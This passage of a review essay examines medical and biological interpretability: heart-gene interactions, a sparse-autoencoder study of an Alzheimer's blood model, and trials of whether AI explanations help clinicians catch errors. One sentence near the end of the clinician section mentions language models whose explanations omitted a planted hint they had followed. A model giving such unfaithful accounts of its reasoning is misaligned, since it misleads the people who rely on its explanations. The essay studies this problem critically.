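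Before the laboratory work, two experts, whom Tang names as Chad Weldy and Euan Ashley, looked at three unlabeled lists of genes and interactions: the top-ranked candidates, some from the middle of the ranking and a random selection. Both experts, who are also authors of the study, preferred the top-ranked list. Hiding the rankings was a useful precaution, but someone choosing at random would have picked that list a third of the time. The list also contained TTN and IGF1R, which Tang describes as well known to affect cell size, so an expert could recognize it without having a view on the new interactions.

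Ashley told Stanford University, in *Researchers investigate genetic interactions linked to heart disease* (2026), that the only way to show causation was to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". The team grew heart muscle cells from stem cells, using one line from a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and one healthy line. They used short pieces of RNA to silence three genes separately and two pairs together. The cells then flowed in single file past a high-speed camera, which allowed the researchers to measure the size of each one. Wang and colleagues report these reductions in median cell size for the highest-ranked pair:

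| Silenced | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | No effect | 3.2% |
| IGF1R | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Both genes | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Sum of the separate effects | 6.6% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 had no effect unless IGF1R was silenced too, as expected if the two genes interact. In diseased cells, the effects of silencing each gene alone add up to exactly the effect of silencing both, so the medians show no interaction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant departure from additivity in both cell lines. They also found that silencing both genes shrank large cells more than small ones, while silencing only one did not, a difference that a median could hide. The evidence for an interaction is therefore easier to see in the healthy cells than in the diseased ones, although the disease was the reason for the study.

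For CCDC141 and TTN, the preprint reports reductions of 5.8% in healthy cells and 3.3% in diseased cells, and the effects were again significantly non-additive. Gene activity in 313 human hearts also linked these two genes, and the link was weaker in failing hearts. The researchers did not silence the third pair, CCDC141 and TNKS, in the experiments the preprint describes. According to Stanford's later account, silencing any pair among CCDC141, TTN and IGF1R significantly reduced cell enlargement.

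Sanchez and Yu report that four of the five genes and gene pairs were confirmed, but they do not name the one that failed. Yu co-authored the heart study and helped develop the method, so this is not an independent assessment. With only five tests, the result is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Biologists already expected at least two of the five targets, TTN and IGF1R, to matter.

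The experiment also had no comparison group, unlike the expert review. All five targets came from the top of the ranking, so nobody knows how often silencing a mid-ranked or random pair of heart genes would have changed cell size. Testing ten such pairs would have shown whether the forest's ranking was better than a biologist's guess.

Some experiments can test an explanation much faster. Sanchez and Yu describe generative causal testing, in which researchers train a model to predict brain activity from language and then summarize the phrases that most strongly activate one region. If the summary is "body parts", a language model writes a story about them, and the researchers scan people as they take in the story. If the explanation is right, the region should respond. Success rates varied and were generally below 80%, but each failure shows that a specific explanation was wrong.

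### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, starts from a much larger black-box model. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting neural networks, worked with Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

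Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente used the Pleiades model to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in these fragments. Pleiades converted each fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A second network combined the embeddings for each region of the genome, then combined the regions into one prediction per person. The company trained this classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The patients and the healthy people were similar in age and sex.

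Goodfire first used probes, which are small models trained to predict one property from the embeddings. If a probe can recover a fragment's length accurately, the embedding must contain information about length. The probes recovered length and methylation well, and the fragment's position in the genome less well. These results show what information is available to the classifier, but not which of it the classifier uses.

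To find that out, Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder. The numbers in an embedding are hard to read one at a time, because each can contribute to several concepts and each concept can be spread over several numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If x is the embedding, a common design calculates

z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + d

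and adjusts W, V, b and d to make the average of ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible. TopK keeps the largest k entries and sets the rest to zero. The second line then tries to rebuild the embedding from the few that remain. Because the autoencoder can use only a handful of entries for each fragment, it tends to give each entry a more specific role. Researchers call the entries features.

For example, an embedding of 4,000 numbers might become 30,000 features, of which 40 are active for a given fragment. Goodfire's version, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features across a whole batch of fragments, so a complicated fragment can use 60 and a simple one 20. The features have no names, so a researcher has to look at which fragments activate a feature and work out what they have in common. If feature 812 is active only for fragments shorter than 140 letters, the researcher might label it "short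 fragment". The label could be wrong, because those fragments may share some other property. The rebuilt embedding also always loses some of the original's information.

Goodfire then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation rather than length. However, Pleiades can easily represent length because it reads DNA one letter at a time, so a longer fragment is a longer input.

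Fragment length has biological meaning because DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between them. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around the core of a spool, and a fragment that includes the connecting DNA has about 167. Goodfire plotted the embeddings in three dimensions and found that they formed a U-shaped curve as length increased, with unusual bends near these values. The details are uncertain because Goodfire describes 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another.

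The next step was to see whether length could detect the disease without Pleiades. Goodfire calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate inputs for only 81 people, so many would appear to predict the disease by chance. The researchers repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the 11 inputs that were chosen at least 90 times. They put these into a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA. They treated rival types of input in the same way:

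| Inputs | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

This is a better comparison than random screening because the other inputs had the same chance to succeed, but it included only 25 people. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to almost perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. Length may well be the better signal, but the sample is too small to show this. The classifier scored 0.51 on a separate set of people with and without Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that it is specific to Alzheimer's. It might also have failed because that dataset came from different people and different samples. Testing both diseases in the same study would separate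 these possibilities.

Goodfire gives no score in the text for the full Pleiades classifier on the same 25 people, so readers can't tell whether the 11-input model is less accurate, or by how much. The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when combined with protein tests. These are success rates for two diseases in other groups of people, so they can't be compared with an AUROC of 0.78.

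Both companies would benefit from a positive result, because Goodfire is promoting its tools and Prima Mente hopes to develop diagnostics and treatments. Goodfire nevertheless warns that fragment length could predict Alzheimer's because of a confounder, and that the intervals are wide. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and cells broke down in the tube, fragment lengths would differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to the brain. Testing on a second group makes such an explanation less likely, unless that group has the same problem.

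Goodfire described validation in larger groups as "underway". Pleiades is also part of SANDBOX, a live clinical study that, according to GEN, is running at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. That study could show whether Pleiades is accurate in ordinary clinics, but accuracy would not prove that the length explanation is right. To test the explanation, the researchers would have to fix the 11 inputs and their weights in advance and apply them to the new patients.

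### What the model uses and how the disease works

Researchers can test whether Pleiades uses fragment length by experimenting on the program. They could shorten the fragments in a patient's data, leave the methylation pattern unchanged wherever possible, and see how much the predicted risk changes. Testing whether Alzheimer's itself changes fragment length requires evidence from patients, such as whether fragments change before symptoms begin or whether damaged brain cells release unusually short ones. GEN reports that Prima Mente is following people over time and collecting both blood and brain tissue, which could help answer these questions.

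Either claim can be true without the other. Pleiades might rely on fragment length only because of how clinics stored the blood. Or the disease might alter fragment length while another model ignored it and used methylation instead. A blood test does not need to measure a cause of the disease, as long as the connection holds wherever doctors use the test. A company looking for a drug target needs evidence of a cause, because changing something that merely accompanies the disease will not help the patient.

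*Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* draws a similar distinction in genetics between functional epistasis, in which genes interact inside cells, and statistical epistasis, a departure from additivity measured across a population. The statistical kind depends on how common the variants are. Suppose two variants affect the heart only when a person has both. If half of people carry each one independently, about 7,400 of the 29,661 people in the heart study would have both. If 5% carry each one, only about 74 would, and a forest would probably miss the interaction even though the cells worked in the same way. A forest trained on another population could therefore give a different explanation of the same biology. Wang and colleagues studied only people of white British ancestry, and could not repeat the genetic analysis elsewhere because no other large collection had both the scans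 and the genetic data.

Accurate prediction is also a poor guide to whether genes interact, because a model could leave out every interaction and lose almost no accuracy. *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank* notes that additive models capture much of the genetic variation in human traits and that researchers have robustly identified few interactions. It suggests that interactions are unlikely to improve predictions much but could still reveal how genes work together.

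The forest in the heart study used variants near CCDC141, whereas the laboratory experiment silenced the gene itself, so the experiment tested a related but different claim. Of the variants in or linked to that region, only 14% are associated with the activity of CCDC141, while 22% are associated with how cells edit the RNA of another gene, FKBP7. The experiment is good evidence that CCDC141 can affect the size of heart cells, but weaker evidence that the variants thicken people's hearts by changing CCDC141.

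In the antibiotic study, the rationale identified part of a molecule but could not show how that part harmed bacteria, because the networks had learned only from chemical structures and the results of growth and toxicity tests. Further laboratory work found that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, a difference bacteria need to produce energy. Wong told the Broad Institute, in *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, that the compounds do this without substantial damage to human cell membranes. A chemist could use the rationale to look for related antibiotics without knowing the mechanism, but would need to understand it to predict how bacteria might become resistant.

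## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Unlike a chemist, who can make a molecule to test an explanation, a doctor usually has to accept or reject a model's output while the patient waits. An explanation is therefore useful if it helps the doctor choose correctly. In most experiments so far, explanations have improved clinicians' accuracy only slightly or not at all. Where they help, they mainly lead clinicians to follow correct advice more often. There is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice.

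### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

A study of what an explanation adds needs a comparison group that sees the model's output alone, because the output might have produced the whole gain over unaided clinicians. Researchers also need to score the cases the model got right separately from the ones it got wrong. A clinician's overall accuracy is

p × A + (1 − p) × R

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, A is the share of right outputs that the clinician accepts, and R is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician replaces with the right answer.

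*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in general, shows why it matters to measure people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Written explanations raised accuracy from 69.9% to 74.6% when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. At these rates, explanations from a model that is right 80% of the time would raise overall accuracy from 63.9% to 67.2%, even though people had become no better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that is right 30% of the time, overall accuracy would fall very slightly.

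A study can make an explanation look helpful by using mostly cases that the model gets right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Any explanation that made people more willing to follow the advice would have looked helpful in that test.

### Trust, satisfaction and adoption

Many studies ask clinicians for their opinion of an explanation instead of measuring their decisions. De Corte, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustful Machine Learning for Antimicrobial Therapy*, showed seven intensive care clinicians a dashboard that explained predicted antibiotic levels in the blood. The clinicians rated the completeness of its explanations at a median of 7 out of 10. Such ratings may help a designer improve the dashboard, but they don't show whether the explanations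 would help anyone choose a better dose.

Trust is a poor substitute for measuring clinicians' decisions because it is only desirable when the model is reliable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies, but more trust could help or harm patients. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, radiologists put the most trust in explanations that resembled clinical reasoning. Another type of explanation let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the system fell when it exposed mistakes. That drop would count against the explanation in a survey of trust, even though finding mistakes is one of the main reasons to provide one.

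A high adoption rate doesn't show that doctors are making better decisions. If doctors accept 95% of the outputs of a model that is right 80% of the time, they accept at least 15 wrong outputs for every 100 the model produces.

Clinicians' opinions of a model's advice can also differ from how they act on it. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

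Two of the eight suggestions were inaccurate. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of those cases wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. The figures for getting both wrong probably overstate how many doctors were following the advice, because nobody diagnosed the X-rays without it. A doctor who would miss each of two hard cases half the time without advice has a 25% chance of missing both. Comparing accurate and inaccurate advice on the same X-rays gives stronger evidence of the advice's effect. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy most on X-rays with abnormalities in places that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart.

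### Sound and biased models for respiratory failure

Gaube and colleagues tested advice without explanations, whereas Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

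Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw AI predictions for six more patients, three from a sound model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
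|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the sound model improved them. Explanations reduced that harm by 2.3 points, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it, though very probably not all. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind did not mitigate the harm. That is a fair reading for a hospital hoping to use them as a safeguard, but the study cannot rule out a modest benefit.

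### The EEG reader study

Jabbour and colleagues used explanations of a black box, so a model built to be interpretable might do better. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested one such model, ProtoPMed-EEG, in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. The model sorts brain recordings from intensive care into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns and "other". Rudin is one of the study's senior authors.

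The model compares each new recording with 45 stored examples, or prototypes. A neural network first turns the 50-second recording into a list of 1,275 numbers, x. If p is the corresponding list for a prototype, their similarity is

s = 64 × (x · p) / (‖x‖ × ‖p‖)

which is 64 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight for each pattern and adds up the results. Thirty of the prototypes represent a single pattern. The other 15 represent a mixture of two, because real recordings often fall between categories. The model had an average AUROC of 0.91, against 0.89 for the black box that supplied its early layers, so interpretability cost nothing here. Like other prototype models, it leaves clinicians to infer why two recordings count as similar, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge.

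Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None of them were EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model and once without. The order was random, which strengthens the design, so some people had the model's help first and others second. When they had help, they saw a prototype similar to the recording and a bar chart of the model's predictions.

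Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight people improved. The person who gained least went from 56% (95% interval 46% to 65%) to 67% (58% to 76%), and the person who gained most went from 41% (32% to 50%) to 80% (71% to 89%). Treating the eight as a sample of possible users gives an average gain of 24 points, with an interval of roughly 16 to 32.

The help clearly worked, but the study cannot show that the prototypes were responsible, because nobody saw the bar chart without them. If the model was right on 85 of the 100 recordings, someone who always chose the tallest bar would have scored 85% without looking at a prototype. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and these were probably easier than average for the model. They did not report separately how users did when the model was wrong. One participant said the AI seemed worst at finding comparable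 recordings.

### Studies that isolate the explanation

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared AI support with and without explanations. Seventy-six dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with only the AI's predicted diagnosis and then also with the features and regions that supported it. Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. The 95% confidence interval for this gain, estimated from the reported P value of 0.013, is roughly 0.6 to 5 percentage points. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

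Participants always saw the explained version second, with the same images, so some of the gain could come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, which makes memory a less likely cause but does not rule out practice. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part under more controlled conditions, the gain was 2.3 points and was not statistically significant.

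Heatmaps added little to a model's predictions when 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, the neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

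*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, but the mixed results make it hard to claim that explanations generally help. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the model was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes.

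### Language models that explain themselves

Most trials of language models compare doctors who can use one with doctors who cannot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Newer results are more favorable. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. It also cites two 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors with language models outperformed unaided doctors on average for several diagnostic outcomes, though the effects varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial.

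These comparisons measure the value of the whole system but don't show what the explanations add, because a chatbot normally gives its answer and its reasons together. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases.

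| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Brackets show 95% intervals. The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

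In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the better results for explanations, but GPT-4's diagnoses were also more accurate when it gave its reasoning. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the difference was not significant. Radiologists still did better with reasoning in another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

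Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, which led doctors to follow wrong diagnoses more than twice as often. Doctors given a single diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those given step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group did better than the single-diagnosis group because they followed correct diagnoses more often. They did so even when the reasoning was wrong, which suggests that they were not checking it closely. The step-by-step group also had only four wrong diagnoses, so a different set of cases might give another result.

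Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied citations, another common way for language models to support their answers. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

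The researchers then looked at the cases where following or rejecting the model mattered most:

| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to the model's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

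Physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. This does not prove that the citation changed their minds, because physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been readier to see support in its sources, and nobody saw the answers without citations. If the citations did cause the switch, a hospital would need to check that each source supports the answer, since a relevant-looking source could be worse than none.

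### How explanations can help or harm

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

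| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. An explanation might therefore reduce automation bias by making the output easier to check, for example by pointing to the one lesion a radiologist needs to look at again.

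It can also increase the bias by giving a wrong answer a convincing justification, a problem that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations contained significant errors but still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Persuasive wording may contribute to the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were designed to persuade. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can also mislead doctors because it looks complete, so they stop considering others.

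An explanation is most likely to help when it exposes an error that the clinician can recognize. Suppose someone enters a patient's urea as 70 instead of 7.0, and the model predicts a high risk of death. An explanation that gives urea as the main reason for the prediction could lead the doctor to notice the typing error. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the doctor knows the normal range for urea. It would not work for the language models whose explanations omitted the planted hint they had followed.

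The explanation also has to give people useful information they would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzed two experiments in which people classified text with AI help. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive writing, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations for that task contained little useful information that people were not already using. Similarly, a radiologist may gain nothing from a heatmap over an obvious tumor.

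The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it, though the evidence is inconsistent. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports in its title that doctors who were not radiologists benefited when the advice was correct. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not other clinicians. Experts may be better at noticing when an explanation makes no medical sense, while other clinicians may gain more from good advice.

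### Short vignettes and real clinics

These experiments may understate the value of explanations. Participants are often new to the system, see a handful of cases online and know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Doctors who used explanations every day might learn which patterns signal a mistake. Cinà and colleagues argue that users' biases are a reason to train them properly, and point out that Europe already regulates training for medical devices.

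This is plausible, but few studies have tested it. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. The evidence on training is mixed. Jackson and colleagues found that teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and that familiarity with AI either had no effect on performance or harmed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive training in AI. The copilot study itself found signs of overreliance even though it used live simulated consultations rather than written vignettes, with a voice-based assistant making suggestions as the doctor talked to the patient.

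*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial published in 2026, provides the most reassuring evidence from real care on whether doctors copy AI advice. If doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it, but a statistical classifier could not distinguish the two sets better than chance (P = 0.81). The result shows no sign of widespread copying, though the notes could have been similar either because doctors carefully checked every suggestion or because they ignored them all. The trial also did not compare explained with unexplained advice.

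In practice, clinicians may ignore good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, so patients' outcomes did not change. Vignette studies can miss this, and they can also miss growing complacency. A doctor who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who suspects that the researchers have planted mistakes. A short experiment may therefore overestimate or underestimate an effect, and a hospital cannot assume that daily use will make a weak explanation useful.

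### Designing a user study before deployment

A hospital can resolve much of this uncertainty for its own model by randomly assigning the clinicians who will use it to work alone, with the model's output, or with the output and the explanation. Both AI groups must see identical outputs, which avoids the main difficulty in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. A fourth group could see a polished explanation written for a different patient with the same prediction. If that group accepts as many outputs as the group with the real explanation, the clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

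The test needs many cases that the model gets wrong. Most should be real errors, shown with the explanations that the model or explanation method actually produced, because invented errors may be unusually easy or hard to spot. The hospital should add deliberate errors for known dangers, such as a mistyped lab value or a misleading referral letter. In a Japanese trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list left out the correct diagnosis in eight of 16 cases. An error rate that high could make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Starting with a run of correct outputs, as Dratsch and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic. The hospital can later use the formula above to weight the results by the model's true error rate.

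A study needs to be fairly large to detect a change in how often clinicians correct a model's wrong outputs. Suppose they correct 50% without an explanation, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% with one. If every decision were independent, the hospital would need about 390 decisions on wrong outputs in each group. But decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. If each doctor saw eight wrong outputs and the correlation between that doctor's decisions were 0.1, the hospital would need about 80 doctors per group. Spitzer and colleagues had between 23 and 30 per group. A single hospital may have to recruit doctors from several others or accept that it can detect only large effects.

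Doctors should work under the same time pressure in a test as in the clinic. Radiologists in the GPT-4 study had no upper time limit, while doctors in the Japanese trial had two minutes per case, according to *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. The hospital can time ordinary cases first and base the test's time limits on them, with the usual interruptions. Explanations take time to read, and a busy doctor might skip them. In the EEG study, people spent an average of 32 seconds on each recording with the model and 25 without it.

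Participants should also receive the training that real users will get. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* describes a study design for lung scans that pairs each of two kinds of introductory tutorial with both explained and unexplained output, in a realistic workflow. A hospital could use a similar design to find out whether training makes its explanation more useful.

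Asking clinicians for their own answer before they see the model's would show when they switched. But it can change how they behave, as it did in a study where lay people priced apartments, so the hospital should ask for a first answer only if clinicians will give one in practice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends piloting the task without explanations to find out what information people miss, then choosing explanations that supply it. The main results should be the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs corrected, each with an uncertainty interval, along with the time per case and the number of dangerous mistakes. If an explanation makes clinicians accept more of both the right and the wrong outputs, the hospital could leave it off their screens and still give it to the developers who look for faults in the model.

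## Whether an accurate model needs to be interpretable at all

If explanations rarely improve clinicians' decisions, a hospital could stop asking for explanations and judge a model by its test results. Several philosophers, doctors and lawyers recommend roughly this. Their critics reply that a test covers only the patients and hospitals in it, and that people who don't know how a model works can't tell whether its results will hold elsewhere.

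### The argument from unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on tested accuracy in 2019. The argument has five steps:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, and some have harmed patients.
3. Careful trials are therefore better evidence than explanations.
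4. The same is true of models, and a less accurate model means more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
5. Doctors should therefore use the more accurate model, unless a simpler one has benefits that make up for the loss.

The first step, that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work, is easy to support. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, repeat London's examples before criticizing the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain why it stabilizes mood. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, says the mechanisms of most of the 4,900 drugs that doctors routinely prescribe are also not known.

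Breast cancer surgery illustrates the second step. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, but trials showed this theory was false.

This history shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works, but explanations may still help researchers decide what to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, which London takes as a sign of how unreliable medical theories are. Cinà and colleagues also point to the low success rate of drug trials, but because trials are slow and expensive, they would be wary of starting many of them on tools whose workings nobody knows. Both views can be right, because an explanation can help a team choose which model to put through a trial even if it no longer matters once the results are in.

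In the fifth step, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but only if nobody has shown that their benefits offset the risks. This objection doesn't apply to an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and the measured gap in accuracy is small on most tables of patient data. The argument is stronger for medical images, where the gap can be larger.

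### Accurate at which task

London also responds to the asthma rule, which made pneumonia patients with asthma look safe. Every patient's outcome depends partly on the care they received, so a model trained on past deaths predicts who will die under existing care. The asthma rule was correct for that prediction, but using the model to decide who could go home would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. London therefore wants hospitals to use each model only for decisions on which it has passed a test, and warns that readable models can lead people to mistake associations for causes.

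The restriction is sensible, but people have to notice when a test and a decision don't match. The pneumonia team noticed because one rule looked medically wrong. With only a black box, they might have learned about the problem from a trial, after patients with asthma had been sent home.

Shah describes a case in which an explanation could do harm. A model for predicting deaths in hospital relied on facts such as a visit from a priest. Doctors who learned this might stop trusting the model, despite its accuracy, and fail to call the family in time. Shah thinks they only needed to know that nine of its last ten predictions of death within 24 hours were right. However, a priest often comes because the staff already expect the patient to die, so the prediction may give them no new information. Doctors could discover this problem from the model's list of predictors, but not from its accuracy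 alone. A trial could also reveal it by measuring whether families were called earlier when doctors used the model.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing a black box. Their answer, called computational reliabilism, is that the doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. They define reliability by comparing two probabilities:

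P(next results are right | reliable process) > P(next results are right | unreliable process that was right before by luck)

Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence that it is reliable could come from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that the results are not artifacts of the model, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts.

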